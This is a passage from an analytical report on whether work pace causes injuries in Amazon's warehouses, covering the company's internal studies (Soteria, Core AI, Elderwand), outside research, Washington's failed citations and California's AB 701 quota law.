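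There are two problems with using this figure to argue for more leave. First, it comes from a regression that the team labelled "not a causal model". The regression measures the leave workers have left, not the leave they have taken, and workers who have used all of theirs may already be ill or exhausted. A later Amazon paper similarly noted that workers with little unpaid leave left may be more prone to injury whatever their job. Second, vacation accounts for about two-thirds of the effect in the published coefficients, paid leave for nearly a third and unpaid leave for less than 3%. Yet unpaid leave was the kind Amazon was considering cutting, from 40 to 26 hours a quarter. The team warned that this cut would increase injury reports by 25%, but its regression implies an increase of little more than 1%. The larger figure must come from another calculation, which the paper does not include.

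### From fewer injuries to faster picking

The first Soteria paper led to proposals to test several levels of unpaid leave and to turn speed discipline on and off. These experiments could have separated the effects of the policies from those of the pandemic, but Amazon's leadership rejected them. According to the team's August 2020 paper, leaders preferred "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without harming productivity or on-time delivery. The paper does not record any objection to the statistics, which matters for judging whether Amazon misunderstood its metric or accepted the injuries.

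Amazon did not ignore everything the team proposed. Its temporary switch to flagging the slowest 3% of workers, instead of the slowest 5%, matched one of the team's suggestions. The August paper also records that a plan to let workers earn unpaid leave weekly, instead of receiving it all at the start of the quarter, had been approved for 2021. The committee overlooked this approval when it said that Amazon had provided no evidence of adopting any recommendation, although the approval does not prove that the change happened.

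In the same paper, the team took up a new question: how fast could people work without raising the risk of injury? It treated this as a constrained optimization, which means making one quantity as large as possible while keeping others within limits. For pickers in robotic warehouses, the problem was:

maximize rate × hours worked × headcount

subject to

injury(x1, …, x8) ≤ τ

|x8 − r(x1, …, x7)| ≤ δ

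lk ≤ xk ≤ uk for k = 1, …, 8

The eight x's are things managers can influence, and x8 is the rate. The function "injury" estimates the daily likelihood of an injury, and τ (tau) is the highest likelihood allowed. Managers can't set the rate directly, so the second condition keeps x8 within a small distance δ of r, the rate the model predicts from the other seven variables. The last condition keeps each variable within a fixed range.

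The team set τ at the current likelihood of 0.5% and got this result:

| Variable | Current | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Rate (items picked per hour) | 282 | 341 |
| Unpaid leave balance (hours per quarter) | 7.4 | 52.7 |
| Hours worked per day | 9.9 | 10 |
| Workers written up | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Social-distancing score | 90% | 92% |
| Voluntary time off (hours per week) | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Headcount, as a share of the maximum | 79% | 100% |
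| Bin fullness | 82% | 80% |

So pickers could work 21% faster at the same individual risk of injury, but only if Amazon also made the seven other changes. Headcount rises by 26% in this solution, so the number of injured workers would rise by about as much. Total output would rise by more than half, so there would be fewer injuries per item picked.

The eightfold increase in write-ups is the most surprising change, because the same paper links write-ups to injuries. The optimizer probably chose it because write-ups raise the predicted rate, while extra leave and emptier bins offset the added risk. It will select any change whose gain in output outweighs the added injuries, and its objective includes no penalty for frightening people.

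The solution also shows signs of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, in which a relationship no longer holds outside its usual range. It requires an average leave balance of 52.7 hours, but full-time workers were receiving only 40 hours a quarter. For packers, the same method produced a recommended rate of 147 items an hour, up from 65. The team admitted that this wasn't feasible for every packing job, because it had grouped them all together in its data.

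The method produces a curve showing the highest achievable rate for each level of injury risk. The same curve also gives the lowest risk at a given rate, so the team could have put safety first and asked how safe picking could become at 282 items an hour. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the 341 solution.

### The job-rotation pilot

In spring 2021, Amazon tested a limit on picking time at its warehouse in Kent, Washington. Earlier research had suggested limiting pickers to 1,900 items a shift, but for simplicity the site instead tried to move them to other work after about three-quarters of a shift. Testing began on one night shift at the end of March and covered all shifts from 2 May.

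Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50%, a statistically significant difference from the rest of Amazon's robotic warehouses. The average picking rate also fell, from 300 items an hour to 260, and packing rates fell by about 16%. The site's managers blamed the slowdown on fuller bins, new hires and the time people needed to learn a second job, and they asked Amazon's leadership to help cover the cost. According to the Senate HELP Committee, picking rates were higher at the end of the pilot than at the start.

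This is the most encouraging result in the documents, and the only one that comes from changing the work. But the pilot covered one site for a few months, without random assignment. People picked both more slowly and for less of the day, so the result can't show which change helped. Rotation may also shift some injuries to the other workers who have to take over the picking. Amazon considered trials at eight more sites in 2022 and has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but it gave the committee no evidence that this grew out of the pilot.

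### Core AI's rebuttal

By 2022 the Soteria team was again linking speed to injuries in robotic warehouses. Shelves there often arrive one straight after another, and the team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new one. Another internal study from about the same time seemed to support the link between speed and injuries. In robotic warehouses, the correlation between monthly recordable injury rates and items processed per hour was 0.76 over 64 months. In the three other types of warehouse it was between 0.01 and 0.28, and the analysts couldn't explain the difference. An Amazon witness later pointed out that the study had not controlled for how long workers had been in the job or for time. The lack of a control for time matters because two measures that both rise over five years will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

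Heather MacDougall, then Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety, had Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, review the Soteria work. Core AI analyzed about 10 million worker-days of picking and 14 million of stowing, and found that faster workers had fewer recordable injuries. Workers handling 250 items an hour had nearly half the daily injury rate of those handling 100. Core AI suggested that workers differ in "frailty", their intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that less frail workers also tend to be more skilled and therefore faster.

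The committee reads this as blaming workers for their injuries, and objects that jobs should fit the people who do them. The objection is fair as a principle of ergonomics, but it overlooks why Core AI raised frailty, which was to caution against concluding that speed protects people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled picker's chance of injury is 1 in 1,000 at 200 items an hour and 2 in 1,000 at 250, while a less skilled picker's is 3 in 1,000 at 150 and 4 in 1,000 at 200. If the first works at 250 and the second at 150, the faster worker is less likely to be injured, even though speed raises the risk for both. Frailty can therefore explain Core AI's result even if speed does cause injuries.

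Core AI's data had three other gaps, all of which its paper acknowledges.

- It had workers' actual rates but not their expected rates. Someone doing 200 items an hour against a target of 250 may be rushing more than someone comfortably doing 260. If the pressure to meet a target causes injuries, actual rates are a poor way to detect it.
- It could not identify people who had slowed down because they were already hurt. One worker told the committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder. If such a worker reports an injury on a slow day, the data links the injury to slow work.
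- It could not follow individuals from one day to the next, so it compared each day's rate with that day's injuries. This might capture a fall or a collision, but many musculoskeletal disorders develop over weeks or months.

Core AI tried to account for differences between workers by looking at days when a warehouse was unexpectedly busy or quiet. On the busiest of these days, pickers handled about 20 more items an hour for reasons unrelated to their own skill, so this analysis comes closer to testing the effect of speed itself. In it, the apparent benefit of working fast was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For pickers who slowed down by 10 items an hour, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.31 fewer recordable injuries per 200,000 hours to 0.58 more. If the effect scaled linearly, the favourable end of the interval for a slowdown of 50 items an hour would be about 1.6 fewer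 injuries, a large improvement on the rate of 5.4 that Amazon's warehouses recorded in most of 2020. The data therefore could not rule out either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm from slowing down.

Longer gaps between shelves were associated with fewer injuries among pickers but more among stowers. Core AI advised against testing longer gaps and suggested testing other changes, such as extra paid breaks, that might reduce injuries without much loss of productivity. Amazon dropped the proposal for longer gaps. In 2023 it instead tested short safety and wellness meetings every two weeks, rather than monthly, for workers in their first six months, and concluded that the meetings reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders in that group.

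Amazon's lawyers have repeatedly cited Core AI's paper as a refutation of Soteria. The paper undermines Soteria's claim about speed in robotic warehouses, but it doesn't examine the earlier findings on discipline or leave. However, Austin Nichols, an economist on the Core AI team, criticized the discipline finding in testimony in October 2023, saying that Soteria had not controlled for confounding factors. Core AI also considered whether its findings mean that Amazon can safely raise the pace, and wrote, "No, we cannot draw that conclusion".

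### Project Elderwand

For Project Elderwand, Amazon's ergonomists modelled the compression on a picker's lower back during each movement and added it up over a ten-hour shift. The total passed their recommended ceiling of 22.5 meganewton-seconds at between 1,690 and 1,940 items, depending on posture. They chose the top of that range, 1,940 items, as the limit, which is about 216 an hour with an hour of breaks.

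Pickers in robotic warehouses averaged 2,398 items a shift in August 2021, and some exceeded 3,000. Even the lowest rate that pickers told the committee they were expected to meet, 350 items an hour, is 62% above the limit.

Elderwand's paper estimates that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That figure is the percentage reduction in items, from 2,398 to 1,940, and assumes that risk falls in exact proportion. The paper also states that every 100 extra items a shift raise injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, in line with the added load on the back. At that rate, cutting 458 items would reduce risk by only 3% to 4%. The committee quotes both of the paper's estimates without noting the conflict. The committee also reports that pickers exceed the recommended compression on the back by up to 41%, but in Amazon's paper that percentage refers to the number of items.

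The team planned to enforce the limit with software that already showed pickers an hourly 30-second prompt to stretch or breathe. After half an hour of work, the software would offer a break to anyone going too fast. Fifteen minutes later, it would show a message encouraging those still ahead to slow down. At the end of the hour, it would stop assigning work to anyone over the limit until their average fell to about 216. The existing prompts, which Amazon had introduced at more than 450 sites, had shown no reduction in recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

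The team designed a randomized trial in which about 25 warehouses would apply the limit for four months while others carried on as usual. It planned to run a pilot at one site first, in August 2022, to check for disruption to operations and harm to workers or customers. The team warned in its paper that a single site would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

Amazon's lawyers later told the committee that the trial run had shown the breaks were "not effective". According to the testimony they cited, the reason was that the software did not sample people's work in a way that let it enforce the limit. Amazon's witness said that, to the best of their knowledge, the company had never enforced the limit in any way. So the trial run showed that this tool could not slow pickers down enough, not that slower picking fails to prevent injuries. Amazon told the committee that it then chose other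 ways to reduce strain. As the committee points out, Amazon could also have lowered the expected rate, which would not have required new software.

### Amazon's reply

In its published reply to the Senate report, Amazon called Soteria "analytically unsound" and said it had never used the study. It added that a Washington judge heard evidence of the study's flaws before ruling in Amazon's favour. In *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a Washington Post story that Senator Bernie Sanders's office reposted, a company spokesperson said Amazon hadn't adopted Soteria because an internal team had concluded that its findings "weren't valid".

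Core AI's review cannot explain the decisions of 2020, because it began in April 2022, about two years after leaders had turned down the first proposals over productivity. The claim that Amazon never used Soteria is also hard to reconcile with the leave plan approved for 2021 and the temporary 3% threshold. Amazon's senior manager for ergonomics testified that cost does not affect whether a safety project gets approved. That may be true of equipment such as adjustable workstations, but Soteria's first proposals would have reduced Amazon's output, and the company's own paper shows that productivity affected the decision to reject them.

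Amazon's main argument in the reply is that injuries should have risen as deliveries got faster if speed caused them. Instead, its US recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75%. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and cutting out steps, not to pushing people harder. But if that is right, delivery speed does not measure how fast anyone picks or packs, so faster deliveries cannot show whether faster picking is safe. The fall in injuries does show that Amazon can make its warehouses safer while delivering faster.

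The reply is stronger on what Amazon has done instead of limiting repetition. Amazon's software now directs people to pick and stow more items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which Amazon says reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. The limit of 1,940 items would have reduced that force by 3% to 4%, according to the load calculation in Elderwand's paper. If the two figures are comparable, Amazon's alternative reduced the force at least as much without slowing people down, though a lower limit would also have reduced repetitive movement of their shoulders and wrists.

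## Outside evidence on work pace, robots and injuries

Researchers outside Amazon cannot see how fast each worker scans, so they rely mainly on surveys of workers and on the injury records that warehouses must submit to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. In Washington State, inspectors also filmed and measured people at work. This evidence shows fairly clearly that Amazon's warehouses record more injuries than other companies' warehouses, but it is much weaker on whether work pace is the reason.

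### Robots and the type of injury

Amazon's own analysts found a strong correlation between speed and injuries only in robotic warehouses. The academics Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found a related pattern when they compared robotic and traditional sites, using public yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that the robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

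An injury is "severe" here if the worker missed at least a day of work, and non-severe if the employer had to record it but the worker missed no work, often because they moved to lighter duties. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary of the study, gives broken bones and bad falls as typical severe injuries, and sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems as typical non-severe ones. But because the categories depend on missed work, a damaged shoulder that puts a worker on light duty for two months counts as non-severe, while a bruised foot that keeps a worker home for a day counts as severe.

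The effect on total injuries depends on how common each type was at the start. If a traditional site had four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the estimates imply 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe at a robotic site, so the total would rise from 8 to 9.5. The total rises whenever the traditional site has more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones (0.40/0.77 = 0.52).

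If robotic sites put more injured people on light duty instead of sending them home, some severe injuries would become non-severe ones without any change in safety. But this would not change the total number of injuries, so it could explain both estimates on its own only if the ratio between the two kinds of injury happened to be close to one to two.

The study's other main result is harder to explain that way. The researchers tested whether sprains and strains rose more than cuts, fractures and bruises during busy periods such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale, and whether that difference was larger at robotic sites. Economists call this a triple difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sprains and strains at a robotic site rise from 10 in an ordinary month to 18 at the peak, while other injuries rise from 5 to 7. Those are increases of eight and two, a difference of six.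 At a traditional site, sprains and strains rise from 8 to 11 and other injuries again rise from 5 to 7, a difference of one. The triple difference is six minus one, or five.

Subtracting the other injuries removes the effect of anything that makes every kind of injury more common at the peak, such as extra staff and inexperienced recruits, and subtracting the traditional site removes the effect of anything that makes sprains more common everywhere at busy times. Simpler figures lack these adjustments. *Same Day Injury*, an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found that injuries at Amazon's warehouses rose by as much as 59% in the peak periods of 2023, but longer hours and new staff could account for part of that rise.

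Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found a relative rise in sprains and strains at robotic sites during peaks, and attribute the increase in non-severe injuries at least partly to more intense work. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less physically exhausting but more repetitive, with expected picking rates two to three times higher in some cases.

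This is the best outside evidence that the pace of work matters, though the injury records don't measure pace. Overtime during the peak adds hours of the same movement, which could cause more shoulder injuries at robotic sites even if nobody picks faster. Amazon also didn't assign robots to warehouses at random, so the 40% and 77% may partly reflect other differences between the sites. If the researchers are right, robots probably prevented some of the worst accidents, and a campaign against fast robotic picking should take that into account.

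### Amazon and other warehouses

By the Senate HELP Committee's count, Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023. The official averages were 4.8 for all warehouses and 5.4 for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees. Amazon's rate was therefore 36% above the first average and 21% above the second. (The committee's own figure for the gap with the whole industry is 31%, because it used OSHA's site-by-site data for that calculation.)

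Amazon prefers the comparison with large warehouses, which is kinder to it in every year. Even so, its rate was higher in all five years for which the committee gives figures:

| Year | Amazon | Warehouses with 1,000 or more employees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 | 55% |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 | 20% |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 | 14% |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 | 3% |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 | 21% |

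The committee has two good objections to this comparison. First, Amazon compares all its warehouses with the average for those with 1,000 employees or more, but only 168 of its 419 warehouses in the 2023 data were that large. Second, those 168 made up about two-thirds of all warehouses that size in the country and employed nearly 80% of the people working in them, so Amazon is largely being compared with itself. The official averages go by the size of each site, although Amazon has said they go by the employer's size.

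The average for large warehouses is also a poor guide to injury rates at Amazon's rivals. If Amazon's large sites had the same injury rate as the company as a whole, other large warehouses would need a rate of only 0.8 to bring the 2023 average down to 5.4, which is hardly believable. The same calculation for 2022 gives them a rate of 6.1. Either Amazon's large sites have lower injury rates than its small ones, or the official survey and OSHA's site data don't match well enough for this calculation.

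When the committee left Amazon out of the industry average, Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023. A company representative told The Nation (2024) that the industry average is inaccurate because competitors report their injuries under different codes. The company has also argued that retailers with shops don't have to separate warehouse injuries from the rest. If the warehouses missing from the data are more dangerous than those in it, the true gap is smaller, but they would have to be very numerous or very dangerous to close it.

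Such a gap is still weak evidence about pace. Amazon may differ from other warehouse operators in its products, its use of robots, its staff turnover and how thoroughly it records injuries. Injury rates also vary widely between Amazon's own sites. One warehouse in Spokane, Washington, had 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, while almost a third of Amazon's sites were at or below the industry average. Comparing the pace expected of workers at the sites with the lowest and highest injury rates would be more informative than comparing Amazon with other firms, but only Amazon has the data to do it.

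Both sides also choose convenient starting years. Amazon reports that its injury rate fell 28% from 2019 to 2023, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. Measured from 2017, the fall is only about 10%. The Strategic Organizing Center reports that the rate fell less than 2% in the three years after Amazon pledged in 2021 to halve it. The committee's figures give a similar result when measured from 2020, but injuries had dropped sharply that year, the first of the pandemic.

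More recent figures show some improvement. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) calculated that in 2024 Amazon's injury rate was still more than 80% above the company's goal for 2025, and that 38% of its US workers were at sites where the rate had gone up since 2023. Amazon then reported that its global recordable rate fell by 14% in 2025, for a total fall of 43%, still less than half, from the high point of 2019. Global figures can't show how far the US rate fell, and without data on work rates for the same years, neither set can show whether people became safer by working more slowly.

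### What workers report

For *Pain Points*, Gutelius and Pinto (2023) surveyed Amazon workers. From April to August 2023 they ran Facebook advertisements aimed at people who listed Amazon as their employer and at areas around its warehouses. Respondents answered up to 98 questions for a chance to win one of fifteen $175 gift cards. To catch impostors, the researchers asked for the code of the respondent's warehouse and included a fake code among the examples. The final sample had 1,484 current workers from 451 sites, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the company's workforce by gender, race and ethnicity.

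Of these workers, 41% said they had been injured on the job at Amazon. The share was higher among those who felt more pressure:

| How often workers felt pressure to work faster | Injured at Amazon |
|---|---|
| Always or most of the time | 53% |
| Sometimes | 38% |
| Rarely | 28% |
| Never | 26% |

Amazon has objected to the survey's use of social media. The concern is reasonable, since injured workers may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about their employer, and weighting by race and gender doesn't correct for that. But the sample doesn't seem to consist mainly of people set on criticizing Amazon, since 64% agreed that workers' safety was a high priority there, 61% said they could meet their rate without risking their health, and a quarter said the job had improved their physical health.

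Too many injured people in the sample would inflate the 41%, but would not by itself produce the pattern in the table. Uneven response rates could produce that pattern only if people who were both injured and under pressure were more likely to respond than either fact alone would suggest.

A bigger problem is that injuries may cause the pressure workers report. The question about injuries covers a worker's whole time at Amazon, while the one about pressure describes the job in general. Someone who hurt their back two years ago may now find the same expected rate much harder to meet. Gutelius and Pinto also found that 53% of injured workers said it was hard to keep up, against 39% of the others. Here too, the difficulty could have led to the injuries or resulted from them.

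Their comparison between types of site avoids part of the problem. At fulfilment centres, which store goods and fill orders, 47% of workers found it hard to keep up and 43% had been injured. At sortation centres, where people sort finished packages by destination, both figures were about a third. A worker's old injury cannot explain why one type of site has a more demanding pace. But the jobs also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the claim about pace without isolating the effect of pace.

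The survey also gives some reason to think Amazon relies on tracking more than its rivals do. Among Amazon workers, 72% said company technology measured their speed in detail always or most of the time, compared with 58% in a separate survey of warehouse workers in general. The figures for being ranked against colleagues were 58% and 46%. Other warehouses clearly do a lot of tracking too, so tracking by itself is unlikely to explain why Amazon's injury rate is nearly twice theirs.

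### How the injury count can be distorted

The recordable injury rate is itself a proxy objective. Amazon pledged to reduce it and publishes its progress every year. The rate can fall without the work getting safer, because whether an injury is recordable under federal rules depends partly on what happens after it.

An employer usually doesn't have to record a strained wrist treated with an ice pack, but it does if a doctor prescribes treatment beyond first aid. The Senate HELP Committee found that staff at AmCare, the first-aid clinic in many Amazon warehouses, often delayed sending workers to outside doctors or kept treating them in-house. It concluded that this lowers the number of injuries Amazon has to record, and that the company's internal data raises serious questions about the accuracy of its records. The committee didn't establish how many recordable injuries were missing.

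The reasons for treating people on site can be innocent, since first aid is quick and many strains need nothing more. Of the 413 injured workers who told Gutelius and Pinto about their visits to AmCare, just over half rated the care good or excellent. But 22% said the staff had discouraged them from seeing an outside doctor, and 12% said the clinic had delayed their request for treatment.

About a third of the injured workers in the survey hadn't reported their injury. Of the 179 who gave reasons, 53% said it wasn't serious, 25% feared negative consequences, and 9% didn't want to spoil their own or their team's clean safety record. Workers who want to keep a clean record can therefore lower the count of reported injuries without anyone in management altering a record.

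Gutelius and Pinto point to a large gap between their results and Amazon's official figures. Among workers who had been at the company for a year or less, 31.6% reported an injury, while Amazon's recordable rate for 2022 was 6.7 per 100 workers. The gap is more striking because many of those workers had been there for only a few months. But the survey counted any injury, including small cuts and bruises that Amazon didn't have to record. If 64% of the injured told a supervisor or the company, as in the full sample, Amazon would have heard about roughly 20 injuries per 100 of these newer workers. Most of those injuries may have needed only first aid. The survey makes it plausible that some recordable injuries went unrecorded, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

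An employer can lower its rate of injuries that keep people off work by preventing them or by giving injured workers light duty, which puts the recorded injury in a milder category. Amazon calls injuries that keep people off work "the most serious" and emphasizes how far their rate has fallen. It had 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 workers, against 1.6 at other warehouses, according to an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, reported in The Nation. Light duty can be good for a recovering worker and is better than losing pay. But because it also lowers the lost-time rate, the large fall in Amazon's rate is weaker evidence of safer work than it appears.

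The same injury can therefore count as serious in one source and not in another. The Strategic Organizing Center counts light-duty cases as serious injuries, and on that basis Amazon's serious injury rate in 2022 was 6.6 per 100 workers, more than double the 3.2 at other warehouses. The robotics study would class many of the same cases as non-severe. Press coverage collected in the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon on Trial* includes Amazon's objection that OSHA has no official measure of "serious injury". The objection to the label is fair, but Amazon reports light-duty injuries to OSHA, and they are part of its recordable rate.

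Under-recording affects some comparisons more than others. The records understate the gap between Amazon and its rivals if Amazon misses more injuries, and overstate it if the rivals miss more. Comparisons over time are reliable only if recording practices stay the same. The triple difference is less vulnerable, because under-recording would distort it only by affecting sprains and other injuries differently at robotic sites during the busiest weeks. That could happen, since a sprain is easier to treat in-house than a fracture and a clinic may be more reluctant to refer people at the peak. But this bias would make the measured increase smaller than the true one.

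### The Washington State case

The main setback for the claim that Amazon's work pace injures people came in a legal case. Washington State has had no specific ergonomics rule since voters repealed one in 2003. The Daily Herald's *Court upholds safety rules* reported that the state's Supreme Court later allowed regulators to act against serious ergonomic hazards under the general duty clause, which covers workplace dangers that no specific rule addresses. The state therefore had no legal limit on work pace to enforce against Amazon and had to prove that particular jobs were dangerous.

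Between May 2021 and March 2022, the state's Department of Labor & Industries issued four citations covering warehouses in DuPont and Kent and a delivery station in Sumner. At Kent, investigators spent three days observing more than 50 workers at 12 tasks, using video and electronic monitors to record how the workers bent, lifted, reached and twisted. The investigators needed a court order because Amazon had at first refused the monitors. They found hazards in almost every task. About 40% of the workers they surveyed had felt pain in the previous week, and two-thirds of those had taken medication for it.

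The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries fined Amazon $7,000 for each of the first three citations. It fined Amazon $60,000 for the fourth, at Kent, because it classed that violation as willful. In *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*, the department explained that Amazon already knew of the hazards from the earlier citations and had consistently denied any link between pace and injuries. The department wanted Amazon to change how people worked, which mattered more than the fines.

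Amazon appealed all four citations to the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, a state agency that reviews the department's decisions. After hearings that lasted about a year, Judge Stephen Pfeifer threw out all four in July 2024. According to The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), he found that Amazon had a robust health and safety programme and that the state had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. Insurance Journal quoted Amazon as saying that the state lacked the evidence to show that the pace of work was hazardous.

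The department asked the board to review the decision. It argued that it had proved Amazon could reduce injuries by changing its equipment, work processes and expectations of employees, and it accused the company of blaming workers for injuries that its own decisions had caused. It added that far more people had been hurt in this case than in any it had brought before. The board refused in October 2024 without explanation. The department then said it would take the case to superior court, which would decide on the same evidence. No superior court ruling appears to have followed.

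The ruling deserves considerable weight because the judge heard months of testimony from both sides and had access to evidence about Amazon's internal research, including Project Soteria. It identifies a weakness in the outside evidence. A site's injury rate cannot show which job hurt people. Measurements of bending and lifting over three days cannot show how many injuries slower work would prevent, and neither can a survey of pain without a comparable group of people working at a gentler pace.

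But the judge was deciding whether the state had proved its case about certain jobs at three sites, and its failure to do so doesn't show that pace didn't cause those injuries. A company can also have a good safety programme and still set a pace that makes the training hard to follow. The department made this argument in a later citation, over drivers loading vans at another site in Sumner. The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says* reported the department's finding that the speed of the work left drivers too little time to lift properly or accept help from colleagues. Amazon disputed that citation as well.

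Federal regulators brought similar ergonomics cases against Amazon and settled them in December 2024. The settlement covered cases at ten sites and, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor announces settlement with Amazon requiring corporate-wide ergonomic measures*, required ergonomic measures at facilities across the country. It may make the work safer, but it does not resolve the dispute over whether pace causes the injuries.

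## Laws on warehouse quotas and monitoring

Washington State lost its case because it could not convince the judge that particular jobs were injuring people, but California regulators can penalize a warehouse employer without proving that anyone was hurt. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021), or AB 701, took effect in January 2022 and regulates work quotas in large warehouses. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill was meant to stop quotas from penalizing workers who follow safety standards or take the breaks they are entitled to.

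### How AB 701 works

The law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, including workers hired through staffing agencies. It defines a quota as a work standard that employers may punish workers for missing. The standard requires workers to reach "a specified productivity speed", complete a set number of tasks or handle a set amount of material within a defined period of up to one shift.

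The examples of quotas in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* include 200 packages an hour and clearing every package from a conveyor belt at the speed the belt runs. The punishment for missing a quota can be as mild as a negative performance review.

AB 701 allows employers to use quotas and sets no maximum pace. Its first requirement is that employers give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them and of what may happen if they miss it. An employer can't punish anyone for missing a quota it hasn't disclosed.

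The law also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (including reasonable time to walk there) or following health and safety rules. The department considers a quota unlawful if a worker who takes these breaks would miss it. In a hypothetical case, a worker can pick 300 items an hour, and rest breaks and bathroom trips take 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A quota of 2,400 items averages 300 an hour over the full shift, but it would be unlawful because the worker can pick only 2,250 in the remaining seven and a half hours.

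Workers have less protection from a pace that wears out their backs and shoulders. AB 701 bans quotas that prevent workers from following existing safety rules, so this ban is only as strict as those rules. Amazon's ergonomists recommended a limit of about 216 items an hour, but exceeding it would not in itself break AB 701. The law does help workers who slow down to follow a safety rule, because employers must count that time as productive.

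Workers who believe that a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask for a description of the quota and their own speed data for the past 90 days. The employer has 21 days to respond. If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the worker's first request of the year, or of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. This right does not cover colleagues' data, which a worker would need to check a ranking.

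The state's labor commissioner enforces the law and can demand an employer's quota and speed records after a complaint. Workers can also sue for a court order. If a quota prevented compliance with the state safety board's regulations, the court can suspend the quota and any punishment that resulted from it.

State safety or workers' compensation officials must notify the commissioner when a site or employer has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the warehouse industry's average, and the commissioner then decides whether to investigate. Based on the national average, the 2023 threshold would have been 7.2 injuries per 100 workers, above Amazon's overall rate but far below the rate at some of its sites. The rule gives employers near the threshold a reason to make work safer, but also another reason to avoid recording injuries.

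The California Labor Commissioner’s Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* describes the first year of enforcement. By 19 December 2022, the office had received 168 reports of violations, many of which made more than one allegation:

| Allegation | Reports |
|---|---|
| Quota prevents compliance with safety standards | 93 |
| Quota prevents bathroom use | 87 |
| Quota prevents meal breaks | 75 |
| Employer did not provide a description of the quota | 68 |

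The office wrote to 1,105 employers asking for their quotas, and only 361 replied. Investigators then visited 654 employers and issued 550 requests for documents. The office did not yet have data on quotas at the warehouses with high injury rates, so these figures don't establish whether anyone's work became slower or safer. A useful test would compare the change in injuries after 2022 at California warehouses with the change at similar warehouses in states without a quota law. A fall in California's injuries would be weak evidence on its own, since Amazon's national injury rate also fell between 2021 and 2023.

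### The fine against Amazon

In May 2024, California's labor commissioner cited Amazon for violating the state's warehouse quota law at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands, east of Los Angeles. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024) put the total fine at $5,901,700. A Washington Post story reprinted by the Sun Journal called it the largest fine the commissioner's office had issued under the law.

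California fined Amazon $100 for each of 59,017 violations, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*. Of these, 46,697 were at Moreno Valley and 12,320 at Redlands. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reported that the violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024. That is about 20 violations, or $2,000, per worker. The state presumably counted each worker repeatedly, perhaps once per pay period.

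California cited Amazon for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Fortune reported that the state also accused Amazon of working people so hard that it put their safety at risk, but the citations were only for the missing notice. The fine is therefore not evidence that the pace of work at the warehouses injured anyone.

Amazon's main defence is that it has no fixed quotas to disclose, because it compares workers with their colleagues. A spokesperson also said the company evaluates performance "over a long period of time" (SupplyChainBrain, *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California*).

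The argument about ranking has some merit because AB 701, read literally, covers only a "specified" speed or a "quantified" amount of work, and a rule that flags the slowest 5% of workers sets neither in advance.

There are also good arguments for the state's view. In the department's conveyor-belt example, the required pace can vary and the employer doesn't have to state it as a number. The comparison with a ranking is imperfect, because the employer controls the belt, while the ranking's cut-off depends on the other workers.

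A stronger argument is that Amazon's system also used fixed numbers. Amazon set the expected rate before the work began, and in 2020 its software proposed warnings for the slowest workers only if they were at or below half that rate. If that condition still applied in 2023, half the expected rate was a specified speed at or below which a worker could be punished. Although the condition makes the system more lenient, it also makes the system look more like a quota under AB 701.

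The point about long periods is weaker. AB 701 limits the "defined time period" to a shift or less, so a target for total monthly output might fall outside the definition. But a rate in items per hour is still hourly even if the employer averages it over several weeks.

Amazon appealed, and the case was still awaiting a hearing in June 2024, according to KQED. No ruling appears to have followed.

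### Why a ranking is hard to regulate

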